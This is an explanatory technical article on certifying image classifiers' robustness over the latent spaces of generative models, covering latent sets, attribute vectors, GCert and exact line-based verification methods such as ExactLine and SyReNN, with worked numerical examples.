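# Robustness certification over the latent spaces of generative models

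## What does it mean to certify a classifier over a latent space?

Robustness certification means proving how a neural network behaves when its inputs change. For an image classifier, a certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same answer for every image in a stated set. The set is usually infinite, so it is impossible to test every image in it.

Robustness certification grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person notices nothing, yet the classifier gets them wrong. Newer attacks kept breaking the defences against them, as Li, Xie and Li recount in *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, and researchers turned to guarantees that hold against any attack. These guarantees nearly always covered a small ball around a photograph, in the space of pixel values. Certification over latent spaces also proves a guarantee for a set of images,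 but it defines the set using a generative model, a network that has learned from data to produce images. The proof can therefore cover changes such as a face ageing or fog coming down over a road.

### The pixel ball

Write an image $x$ as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. A classifier $f$ computes one score per class from it, and its answer, $f(x)$, is the class with the highest score. The usual certificate states that

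$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|$ measures the size of the change. The most common choice, $\ell_\infty$, gives the largest change in any single pixel, while $\ell_2$ gives the Euclidean distance over all pixels. Li and colleagues formulate certification as minimising the margin over the ball, where the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If the minimum is positive, the certificate holds. The same formulation applies to sets that are not balls.

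The balls usually used for certification are small. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, use the standard radii of 0.031 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. On the usual scale of 255 brightness levels, 0.031 is about eight levels. When a photograph with a dark edge against a bright background is shifted one pixel to the right, some pixel jumps from near 0 to near 1, so the $\ell_\infty$ distance is close to 1, about thirty times the CIFAR-10 radius. Rowe and colleagues scaled, rotated and shifted every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, and none of the altered copies fell inside the usual balls. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) makes the same criticism of $\ell_2$, noting that a shift a person barely notices can produce a large distance in every such norm.

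Fog and a turned head move an image even further in pixel space, since fog pushes almost every pixel towards grey and a turned head replaces most of the face. Enlarging the ball to include such changes does not help. At $\epsilon = 1$, the $\ell_\infty$ ball contains every possible image, including other people's faces and pure static, and no useful classifier gives them all the same label. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* that even guarantees for balls of modest size largely cover changes that never occur in reality.

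Robustness inside the ball mostly doesn't carry over to changes outside it. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that the best classifiers of the time failed on plain rotations and translations. In the experiments of Rowe and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks kept 53% accuracy under a strong attack of that type, but 18.5% when the attacker could instead rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. A network with no defensive training had 26% accuracy against the same rotations and shifts.

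Rotation in the plane can be handled with a formula that gives the new image for any angle. Researchers can put that formula in front of the classifier as an extra layer and let the angle vary. No such formula exists for turning a head, because a photograph of the left profile lacks the pixels of the right ear. Averaging two photographs doesn't work either. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, show that the pixel-by-pixel average of two views of one head is a nonsensical double exposure, whereas a real head halfway between the two poses would face the camera. The in-between images therefore need another source.

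### Generative models

A generative model turns a vector $z$, the latent code, into an image $G(z)$. The space of all codes is the latent space. Nearby codes usually give similar images, so the image changes gradually along a path through the latent space. Certificates normally start from a particular photograph, so it matters whether the model also has an encoder $E$, which maps an image back to a code.

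In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random noise, typically Gaussian, into an image. The generator is trained to fool a second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. A GAN has no encoder, so finding a code for a given photograph requires searching for one or training an extra network, and the decoded image usually matches the photograph only approximately.

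A variational autoencoder (VAE) has both an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each latent coordinate. A random draw from that distribution gives the code, and the decoder turns the code into an image. Training rewards faithful reconstruction and pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution. That pull keeps the codes close together around the origin, so points between two codes tend to decode into sensible images.

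In a conditional VAE, the encoder and decoder both receive an extra input, which can be a description or an image. *Generate and Verify* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) uses a car's distance from a lane marker and its angle to the line, and leaves $z$ to account for whatever those two numbers do not describe. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses a decoder that takes a clean picture together with $z$ and returns the same picture in fog, for example, so $z$ describes the change to the picture.

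A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible layers. One common type, the affine coupling layer, splits its input into two halves, leaves the first half unchanged, and uses it to compute a scaling and a shift for the second. Because the output still contains the first half, we can recompute the scaling and shift and undo them exactly. The encoder of a flow is the generator run backwards, so each image has exactly one code, and decoding that code returns the image. However, as Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) point out in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, a flow cannot change the dimension of its input, so the code of a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 coordinates.

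### Joining the generator to the classifier

Choose a set $Z$ of latent codes. It might be the segment between the codes of two photographs or a ball around one code; *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) works with latent directions, one for each type of visible change. Decoding every code in this latent set gives the perturbation set, the images that the certificate covers. A certificate over the latent space is then a proof that

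$$f(G(z)) = y \quad \text{for every } z \in Z,$$

where $y$ is the correct class.

The generator and the classifier are both stacks of layers, so they can be joined. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow and Gupta, 2019) describes "rewiring" the generator's output to the classifier's input, which gives a single network that takes a code $z$ and outputs class scores. Certifying the classifier over an oddly shaped set of images then becomes an ordinary verification problem over a simple set of codes. In the field's annual competition, summarised in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), a problem consists of a network, a condition on its input, a condition on its output, and a time limit. For latent-space certification, the network is the combined generator and classifier, the input condition is $z \in Z$, and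 the output condition is a positive margin.

The joined network often has far fewer inputs than the classifier alone. In the simplest lane-marker experiment of Serrano and colleagues, the decoder makes a 16-by-16 image from two numbers, so the verifier searches a rectangle in the plane instead of a region of a 256-dimensional space. The verifier also reports a failure as a distance and an angle, which an engineer can use without having to interpret an image. But the joined network is deeper. Hanspal and Lomuscio object that a verifier must push the latent set through all of the generator's layers before it reaches the classifier, and that this takes a lot of computation when the decoder is good enough to be useful.

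Such a proof covers only decoded images, so Serrano and colleagues speak of correctness "modulo the learned decoder". How well it applies to real photographs depends on how closely the generator imitates them, which has to be assessed separately.

### Carrying a set through the layers

Many networks in this literature alternate linear layers, which form weighted sums, with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero ($\text{ReLU}(t) = \max(t, 0)$). The graph of a ReLU is two straight pieces that meet at zero, so the whole network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into finitely many regions, and on each region the output is a linear function of the input. Composing two piecewise linear networks gives another one. But most image generators end with a smooth S-shaped function that squeezes each pixel value into a fixed range, as Wu and colleagues note, so they are not piecewise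 linear.

The simplest way to carry a whole set through a network is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number by a range that is certain to contain it. Suppose the latent code is a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the generator makes a two-pixel image with $p = \text{ReLU}(2z - 1)$ and $q = \text{ReLU}(z)$, and the classifier's margin is $m = q - p + 0.3$. Then

$$p \in [0, 1], \qquad q \in [0, 1],$$
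$$m \in [\,0 - 1 + 0.3,\; 1 - 0 + 0.3\,] = [-0.7,\; 1.3].$$

The lower end is negative, so this calculation proves nothing, even though the margin is always positive. The margin rises from 0.3 at $z = 0$ to 0.8 at $z = 0.5$, then falls back to 0.3 at $z = 1$. The bound of −0.7 corresponds to an image with $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, which this generator cannot make because $p = 1$ requires $z = 1$, where $q$ is also 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two pixels as if they varied independently. Splitting the range of $z$ at 0.5 and 0.75 and repeating the calculation on each piece gives lower bounds of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.05, which are all positive and so prove that the margin is positive over the whole range.

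A method is sound if it never certifies a false property. Interval arithmetic is sound because its ranges always contain the true values. A method is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. A single pass of interval arithmetic is not complete, because the ranges may also contain other values, as the two-pixel image shows. Repeatedly cutting $Z$ into smaller pieces makes it complete, since the method can confirm any margin that is positive throughout $Z$ once the pieces are small enough. But the number of pieces can become very large. Halving every coordinate once makes four pieces for a two-dimensional code and more than $10^{19}$ for a 64-dimensional one.

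Other complete methods split cases on whether each ReLU is on or off, and in the worst case the number of cases also grows exponentially. Li and colleagues report that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Practical verifiers therefore often return "unknown". The competition's scoring reflects the field's view that a wrong answer is much worse than an inconclusive one. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

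### Deterministic, probabilistic and statistical guarantees

Mirman and colleagues give the example of a baldness classifier and the segment of latent codes that runs from a head facing left to the same head facing right. A deterministic guarantee covers every code on that segment.

No deterministic guarantee is possible if the classifier is wrong at even a few angles. A probabilistic guarantee is a proved bound on a fraction, for instance that at least 95% of the segment decodes to images the classifier gets right. The bound itself holds with certainty. Changing the constant 0.3 to −0.1 in the two-pixel example makes the margin positive only for $z$ between 0.1 and 0.9, so no deterministic certificate exists, but a probabilistic one can guarantee the right answer on 80% of the segment. Mirman and colleagues obtain such bounds by assigning a weight to each piece of the set and adding up the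 weights of the pieces on which the answer is provably right.

A statistical guarantee comes from sampling and holds with a stated confidence. Fijalkow and Gupta estimate that 10,000 random codes are enough to measure the fraction of correct answers to within about one percentage point. Using this method, they found that a small digit classifier with 99.79% accuracy on the standard test set got only 92.82% on the output of a GAN trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) presents a tool, PROVERO, that keeps running tests until it has enough to establish the desired property. Sampling scales well because it only requires running the network, but it cannot by itself show that there are no failures. If one code in 10,000 fails, a random sample of 10,000 codes misses every failure about 37% of the time.

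(The vocabulary is not settled. Li and colleagues use "probabilistic" for methods whose certificates hold only with high confidence, which are statistical in the sense above.)

Randomized smoothing uses samples to establish a statement about every point in a ball, but it does so by changing the classifier. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, a theorem gives a radius within which the vote cannot flip. Niazi and colleagues use 100 noisy copies for the certificate and accept a failure probability of 0.001. If all 100 copies agree, we can be 99.9% confident that the winning class would receive at least 93.3% of an unlimited number of votes, and the certified radius is 1.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies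 the same theorem in a generator's latent space, adding the noise to $z$ before decoding, which gives a certified ball of codes. The certificate covers only the voting classifier, so the original $f$, applied once to a single decoded image, may still be wrong inside that ball.

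## How is a visible change written as a set of latent codes?

A guarantee about ageing requires a set $Z$ of latent codes that generate the same face at different ages, preferably with nothing else changed. Researchers use line segments between two codes or along a direction, balls or boxes around a code, and regions that contain most of the codes likely to be sampled.

### A segment between two images

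If two images show the beginning and end of a change, we can encode both and join their codes $e_1$ and $e_2$ with a straight line:

$$Z = \{\, e_1 + \alpha (e_2 - e_1) : 0 \le \alpha \le 1 \,\}.$$

Mirman and colleagues did this with a photograph of a turned head and its mirror image. The photograph came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young". None of these attributes describes the pose, so a network that detects them should make the same predictions all along the segment. Mirman and colleagues proved that at least 32 of the 40 predictions never changed.

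The formula does not guarantee that the images in between show only a turning head. Yuan, Wang and Su make this objection in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* when discussing GenProve, a later verifier from *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021). The person's apparent gender may change along the way, and a segment from an image to a copy rotated by 30 degrees may pass through one rotated by 90. The second image may also be unavailable. Certifying a change in a dog's posture, for example, would require pictures of the same dog standing and lying down.

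*Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) describes another drawback of straight lines. In a 100-dimensional latent space with standard normal codes, nearly every random code has a length close to 10. The midpoint of two such codes has a length of about 7, more than four standard deviations too short, so the generator has had almost no training there. White recommends following an arc instead. Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) reports that images deteriorate along long straight paths while curved paths end in meaningful images, but *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (Jahanian, Chai and Isola, 2019) found straight paths as effective as curved ones. Straight lines suit certification because an algorithm can compute a ReLU network's output along them exactly.

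### A segment along an attribute vector

A direction can take the place of the second image. An attribute vector $a$ is a latent direction along which one visible property increases, and the set is

$$Z = \{\, z + t\,a : |t| \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) uses this segment to describe everyone who differs from a given person in only one attribute, such as skin tone. Adding a multiple of each attribute's vector extends the description to several attributes.

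Mirman and colleagues used a one-sided version to add a moustache to a face, moving along the segment from its code $z$ to $z + 2m$, where $m$ is the moustache vector. They proved that 30 of the 40 attributes stay constant along this segment. The prediction for "no beard" was correct on only about 83.5% of it.

### Balls, boxes and likely regions

A ball around a code $z$, $\{z' : \|z' - z\| \le r\}$, contains small changes in every latent direction and in all combinations of directions. We can define it without first finding a direction, but we have to decode samples from it to name the visible changes it contains.

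A box limits each coordinate separately, so it suits a latent space whose coordinates have a meaning, such as the distance and angle that Serrano and colleagues use. In a benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a conditional GAN generates the view from a car with another vehicle at a chosen distance ahead. The box lets that distance and the latent variables vary over small ranges. The verifier has to prove that the distance predicted from the image stays within a slightly larger range around the same centre. With a conditional VAE, the clean photograph stays fixed and only the code for the fog varies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as building a generative model into the specification.

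A region of high probability, $\{z : p(z) \ge \tau\}$, contains all codes whose density $p(z)$ is at least $\tau$. For standard normal codes it is a ball around the origin, and in 100 dimensions a ball of radius about 11.2 contains 95% of all codes. Such a region suits Fijalkow and Gupta's proposal to assert robustness "globally", over a large and representative set of generated images, instead of around each example in a finite test set. Its codes generate many different objects, so the correct answer has to be known for each code, for instance because the generator makes only one class. Normalizing flows also assign a density to each image itself.

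### Computing an attribute vector

The simplest recipe subtracts one average from another:

$$a = \bar z_{\text{with}} - \bar z_{\text{without}}.$$

White computes a smile vector this way, from the codes of faces with and without a smile. The other common method trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of codes and takes $a$ to be its normal, the unit vector perpendicular to the decision boundary. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, did this for a GAN after training an encoder to recover its codes. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, didn't need an encoder because they drew 500,000 random codes, decoded them, and had a separate network label the images. They model the score for an attribute as $\lambda\, n^\top z$, where $n$ is the normal and $\lambda$ a constant, so a step of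 $\alpha n$ raises the score by $\lambda\alpha$.

Both recipes can go wrong when attributes are correlated. Imagine a latent space with two coordinates, where the first is 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for an open mouth and 0 otherwise. White gives the proportions in CelebA: 36% of faces smile with an open mouth, 12% smile with a closed mouth, 12% have an open mouth without smiling, and 40% do neither. The mouth is therefore open in 36/48 = 75% of smiling faces and 12/52 = 23% of the others, and the smile vector is

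$$a_{\text{smile}} = (1,\ 0.75) - (0,\ 0.23) = (1,\ 0.52).$$

A full step along this direction also opens the mouth halfway, even though this latent space separates the two attributes perfectly. Using the normal of a linear classifier as the direction reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the codes scatter around the four corners with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard linear discriminant has a normal proportional to $(1, 0.30)$, because an open mouth is evidence of a smile.

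White duplicates the rarer kinds of face until all four combinations are equally common. The mean codes become $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, and their difference is the correct smile vector, $(1, 0)$. Shen and colleagues instead subtract from one normal, $n_1$, its component along the other, $n_2$, which gives $n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2$. This works if $n_2$ doesn't also encode the first attribute. In the example, however, the uncorrected mouth vector is $(0.52, 1)$. Removing its component from the smile vector leaves a multiple of $(1, -0.52)$, so moving a code in that direction adds a smile but also closes the mouth.

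*Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (Doubinsky et al., 2021) measured the effect on a GAN trained on high-resolution CelebA faces. Most of the generated people with glasses were old men, and most of those without were young women. A separate network scored each attribute, and the table gives the average change in each score after a fixed step.

| Direction | Method | Glasses | Male | Young |
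|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | classifier normal | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.29 |
| Glasses | with projection | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Glasses | balanced sample | 0.32 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Youth | classifier normal | −0.04 | −0.31 | 0.15 |
| Youth | with projection | −0.02 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Youth | balanced sample | −0.02 | −0.13 | 0.14 |

The uncorrected youth direction changed apparent gender twice as much as age. Even after balancing, the two changed by almost the same amount.

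Balancing also requires labels. *Smiles in Profiles* (2022) states that the method assumes unlabelled attributes are uncorrelated with the one of interest. White found a case where this assumption failed. Subtracting a "blurry" vector sharpened the images but also brightened them, apparently because the people labelling CelebA tended to call dark pictures blurry, and the dataset has no brightness label to balance. White solved this by blurring photographs with a filter and taking the difference between the codes of the blurred and original versions.

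An entangled vector can still give a valid certificate. A proof over the segment $z + t\,(1, 0.52)$ is correct for every image on it, but the segment contains no smile with a closed mouth. If the proof fails, the user cannot tell whether the smile or the open mouth was responsible.

### GCert

Yuan, Wang and Su designed their framework, GCert, to represent the full range of a visible change as a single line segment in latent space. The segment runs from the image's code $z$ to $z' = z + \delta_{\max}\, s$, where $s$ is a unit vector in the direction of the change and $\delta_{\max}$ is the change's largest extent. They require the latent space to have two properties, which they call independence and continuity.

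Independence means that moving along $s$ alters only one property. GCert looks for such directions in the Jacobian $J(z)$, the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each latent coordinate. A small step $\Delta z$ changes the image by about $J(z)\,\Delta z$. GCert splits $J^\top J$ into a low-rank matrix and a noise matrix, then applies a singular value decomposition to the low-rank part. This gives perpendicular directions that change the image, while the remaining directions have little effect on it. To alter only the eyes, GCert takes the directions that change the eye pixels and projects them onto those that leave the rest of the picture unchanged. It found about 35 directions that alter a whole face in high-resolution portraits, but only two to four for the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10.

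A direction can change several features at once even if it is perpendicular to the others. In the smile example, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, yet each changes both the smile and the mouth. *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2024) tested GANSpace and SeFa, two other methods that find perpendicular directions without labels, and found that their gender directions were correlated with age and race. The Jacobian also describes only very small steps away from $z$, but a certificate may need to cover a long one.

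Continuity means that distances between images stay roughly in proportion to distances between codes. For some constant $C$,

$$\tfrac{1}{C}\,\|z - z'\| \;\le\; d\big(G(z), G(z')\big) \;\le\; C\,\|z - z'\|,$$

where $d$ measures how different two images are in content. The upper bound rules out sudden jumps, and the lower bound prevents two codes from giving the same image. (The lower bound cannot hold in every direction if some directions leave the image unchanged, but a segment only needs it along $s$.) To impose continuity, Yuan and colleagues retrain the generator with an extra penalty. At each step they draw two codes $z_0$ and $z_T$ and a point $z_\lambda$ a fraction $\lambda$ of the way between them, and penalise

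$$\big\|\, G(z_\lambda) - \lambda\, G(z_T) - (1-\lambda)\, G(z_0) \,\big\|.$$

Their printed formula has a different sign on the last term, which does not match their description of it. This penalty alone would make every in-between image an overlay of the two endpoint images. The generator's original training objective, which they keep, has to counteract this. They estimated $C$ on 10,000 inputs per dataset and got values between 2 and 5. These values are encouraging, but a training penalty and a sample do not prove a bound for all codes.

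If both properties hold, the segment from an image to its 30-degree rotation contains every smaller rotation and nothing else. The same method works for shifts, scaling and shearing once the training data include altered copies. It also works for facial changes such as opening the eyes or recolouring the hair. Weather and artistic styles instead use a separate generator for each style, which takes a photograph and a number for the strength of the effect. The segment is then a range of that number.

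### What GCert certified

Yuan and colleagues describe GCert as the first method to give complete certification for such changes with moderate computation. For a network with $L$ layers of at most $N$ neurons, they give the complexity of complete certification as $O((2^N)^L)$ usually and $O((N^2)^L)$ along a segment. The latter is polynomial in the width $N$ when the depth is fixed, but it still grows exponentially with depth. The reduction comes from the segment being one-dimensional, so it applies to any straight segment, whether or not the images on it make sense. It also requires a piecewise linear generator, so Yuan and colleagues replaced the smooth final layer of two of their GANs with ReLU units.

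They report complete certification only for geometric changes to MNIST digits. For 100 test images they computed how far each digit could change before the network's answer did, at under four seconds per image. The averages were:

| Digit classifier | Rotation | Shift (pixels) | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 41.1° | 6.5 | 32% |
| 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 52.9° | 7.6 | 39% |
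| 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 72.3° | 9.1 | 44% |
| the same, trained on altered copies | 90.0° | 9.3 | 51% |

For faces, GenProve bounded the fraction of each segment on which a network gave the same answer about whether two photographs show the same person. When the change was a turn of the head, the answer stayed the same on at least 97.6% of the segment on average. For changes to the eyes, including added glasses, the fraction was between 60.3% and 69.7%.

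The weather experiments used 500 road scenes and an incomplete verifier to check a network that chooses a steering angle. The verifier certified 97.5% of scenes in light rain and 70.9% in heavy rain. The corresponding figures for fog were 96.2% and 61.7%. Some of the scenes it failed to certify may still be robust, because its bounds can be loose.

### Precise relative to the generator

Yuan and colleagues call their input sets "precise", meaning that a set contains all the changed images and no others. They argue that if the segment missed a changed image, two different codes would have to produce the same image, which would violate continuity. This assumes that every changed image has a code. A real photograph of the dog lying down may have none, and Yuan and colleagues accept that GCert cannot certify changes absent from the generator's training data. The set is therefore precise only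 about the images the generator produces along the segment, and may omit real photographs of the same change.

The same distinction affects Yuan and colleagues' comparison of GCert with DeepG, a tool that uses the formula for a rotation or shift to compute a range for each pixel. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, the average width of these ranges was 0.120 with DeepG and 0.075 with GCert. For shifts of up to four pixels, the widths were 0.144 and 0.087. Yuan and colleagues describe their sets as around 60% tighter, but DeepG's ranges are roughly 60% wider than GCert's, which makes GCert's about 40% narrower.

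More importantly, the two tools bound different images. DeepG's ranges contain every true rotation of the photograph, plus some extra images. GCert's ranges contain the generator's imitations of those rotations, and they could be narrower partly because the generator misses some of the real ones. At random points on a segment, Yuan and colleagues drew the smallest rectangle around the object and checked that it had not moved, turned or stretched further than the endpoints allow. They did this instead of comparing pixels because different ways of rotating a digit give different pixel values. Every check passed, which is good evidence that the segments contain no excessive changes, but not that they contain all the changes they should.

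### How far to step, and who decides

The training data limit how far a latent step can change an image. When Jahanian and colleagues kept zooming in on a generated Persian cat, the cat eventually stopped growing, and when they zoomed out too far, the picture became unrealistic. A direction that turned red sports cars blue did not do the same to fire engines, nearly all of which are red in the training photographs. Yuan and colleagues found the same limit in a controlled test with pictures of a single square. The generator could reproduce a change only up to the largest extent in its training data, although it could fill in intermediate values missing from that data.

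The distribution of codes gives a rougher limit on the length of a step. The coordinate of a standard normal code along any unit direction is also standard normal, and Shen and colleagues calculate that fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 units from an attribute's boundary. A step beyond that distance reaches codes the generator almost never received in training.

Step sizes from different papers are hard to compare. Denton and colleagues scale their vectors to length 1 and let $t$ run from −1 to 1, while Mirman and colleagues take twice an unscaled difference of means. Yuan and colleagues use the average change in the pixels that differ as a common scale, but this is a poor measure of how much older a face looks.

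Peychev and colleagues have a "data regulator" choose the generator, the attribute vector and $\epsilon$ as part of defining who counts as similar. In their experiments, the researchers made these choices themselves. A regulator can set a limit on rotation in degrees without looking at any pictures, but to set a limit on skin tone, the regulator has to decode the end of the segment and judge whether the face there still counts as the same person.

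## Can a network's answers along a latent line be computed exactly?

A network's answers along a line segment in latent space can be computed exactly if the network is piecewise linear. Such a network bends the segment into a finite chain of straight pieces, so an algorithm can list them all. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) introduced ExactLine, an algorithm that does this, in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* and applied it to classifiers. It works the same way on a generator joined to a classifier, but there the number of pieces can grow until the computer runs out of memory.

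### Following the segment through the layers

ExactLine keeps a list of points on the segment, starting with the two endpoints. For each point, it stores the current layer's output.

A linear layer turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so the algorithm just applies the layer to the stored points. A ReLU layer can bend the segment wherever the input to one of its units changes sign. Suppose the input to one ReLU is $q$ at one end of a piece and $r$ at the other. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, the input is $q + \alpha(r - q)$, which is zero at

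$$\alpha = \frac{-q}{r - q}.$$

If this $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, the algorithm adds a point there. Once it has done this for every ReLU in the layer, no ReLU's input changes sign inside a piece, so the layer is linear on each piece. The algorithm then applies the ReLUs to the points and moves on to the next layer. Linear maps preserve ratios along a line, so a point added 30% of the way along a piece in an inner layer is also 30% of the way along the matching piece of the latent segment, which gives the point's latent code.

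After the last layer, each class score is linear between neighbouring points. The algorithm finds where the class changes by applying the same formula to the difference between two scores. This gives the exact fraction of the segment on which each class has the highest score. A certificate only requires checking the margin at the listed points, because the margin on each piece is the minimum of several linear functions, and such a minimum is always lowest at one of the ends.

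The result is exact only if the arithmetic is exact. Sotoudeh and Thakur use ordinary floating-point numbers, so rounding can slightly misplace the points. They found these errors small in practice, but a strict proof would need either a second pass in higher precision or a margin clearly larger than the rounding error.

### A path with a bend

Take a generator that makes a two-pixel image from one number $t$ between 0 and 1, and a classifier with margin $s$:

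$$x_1 = \text{ReLU}(1 - 2t), \qquad x_2 = \text{ReLU}(2t - 1),$$
$$s = 0.4 - x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The inputs to the generator's two ReLUs are $(1, -1)$ at $t = 0$ and $(-1, 1)$ at $t = 1$. The formula gives $\alpha = -1/(-1-1) = 0.5$ for the first ReLU and $\alpha = 1/(1+1) = 0.5$ for the second. Both inputs change sign at $t = 0.5$, so ExactLine adds one point there. The input to the classifier's ReLU, $x_1 - x_2$, also reaches zero at $t = 0.5$, so ExactLine adds no other point.

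| $t$ | Generator's ReLU inputs | Image $(x_1, x_2)$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(1, -1)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | $0.4 - 1 + 1 = 0.4$ |
| 0.5 | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ | 0 | $0.4 - 0 + 0 = 0.4$ |
| 1 | $(-1, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | −1 | $0.4 - 0 + 0 = 0.4$ |

The margin is 0.4 at all three points and linear between them, so it is 0.4 on the whole segment. The certificate holds.

Many faster verifiers would fail here. They enclose the images in a convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Any convex set that contains both end images, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, also contains their average, $(0.5, 0.5)$. For that image,

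$$s = 0.4 - 0.5 + \text{ReLU}(0) = -0.1.$$

The classifier gets this average image wrong. The classifier's margin simplifies to $s = 0.4 - \min(x_1, x_2)$, which is negative whenever both pixels are brighter than 0.4. The generator never makes such an image, since every image it makes has one black pixel. But any convex set that contains the generated images also contains their average, so a verifier that must certify every image in such a set cannot exclude the average, however tight the set is.

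With real faces, averaging the two end images produces a double exposure of two head poses. Mirman and colleagues say most existing verifiers cannot handle the set of generated images because it is not convex. They tested this on segments between 100 pairs of handwritten digits. Two verifiers based on zonotopes, a family of convex shapes that computers can process quickly, proved nothing about any pair, while an exact method like ExactLine settled them all.

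The argument applies to a single convex set around the whole path. In the two-pixel example, cutting the segment at $t = 0.5$ leaves two straight lines of images. Each is convex, so a convex method can then prove the property. A real generator may bend the path thousands of times, but a verifier does not need to cut at every bend if the property holds with some margin.

### What exact lines have shown

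Sotoudeh and Thakur first used ExactLine on a network from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Along one line of head-on approaches, they found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a region of "weak left". This stretch did not appear in their comparison plot, which was made by testing a finite number of points on the line.

They also computed integrated gradients exactly for the first time. This method measures how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's answer by adding up the network's gradient along the line from a black image to the photograph. The gradient is constant on each piece of the line, so the integral becomes a finite sum. On three CIFAR-10 classifiers, the recommended approximation was off by 24% to 45% on average.

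In a third experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur found many linear pieces of the network between a photograph and its adversarial copy, whereas a well-known explanation of adversarial examples assumes that both lie on the same piece. They found up to five times fewer such pieces in networks trained to resist attacks than in ordinary ones, so exact certification should take less computation for the resistant networks.

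The lines from a black image to a CIFAR-10 photograph had between about 2,600 and 14,000 pieces on average, depending on the classifier. In later timings on a desktop processor, 100 lines took 21 seconds for a small convolutional network, 183 seconds for a medium one and 616 seconds for a large one. Some networks for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, took over an hour, mostly because of layers that pick the largest value in each patch of the image. Storing the points for ImageNet networks often took hundreds of gigabytes.

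### From lines to planes

A line covers only one change at a time, so covering every combination of two changes, such as age and smile, requires a two-dimensional latent set. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) extends the method to flat polygons, storing each as a list of its corners in counter-clockwise order. When a ReLU's input changes sign inside a polygon, the input is zero along a straight line across it. The algorithm adds a corner at each of the two points where this line crosses an edge, then splits the polygon along the line. After the last split, the network is linear on every polygon, so checking the corners is enough to certify the whole region.

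They tested this on eight two-dimensional slices of the ACAS Xu input space, varying two inputs in each. The network divided each slice into 31,000 to 39,000 polygons, which SyReNN found in 10 to 13 seconds. They also ran DeepPoly, a verifier that computes bounds instead of exact values, on a grid of squares. With 625 squares, DeepPoly took 8 to 10 seconds but left most of the interesting region undecided. It took over two minutes with 10,000 squares and still located the boundaries imprecisely.

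In the worst case the number of polygons grows exponentially, although Sotoudeh and Thakur did not see this in their tests. But ACAS Xu networks have only a few hundred ReLUs, while a face generator can have tens of thousands. The method is also hard to extend beyond two dimensions. A polygon's edges join neighbouring corners, but a solid in higher dimensions also has faces of every lower dimension, and tracking them took too much computation.

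### Why generators are harder than classifiers

Each ReLU changes sign at most once on a straight piece, so a layer of $d$ ReLUs cuts a piece into at most $d + 1$. After $l$ such layers there can be up to $(d+1)^l$ pieces. Even tiny networks can produce this kind of growth. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a network with four ReLUs per layer, where each layer multiplies the number of pieces by four. Ten of these layers, with 40 ReLUs in total, give more than a million pieces.

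Typical networks are far from this worst case. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of pieces along a line or curve is proportional to its length times the number of neurons. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that most ReLUs in their classifiers never changed sign along a given line.

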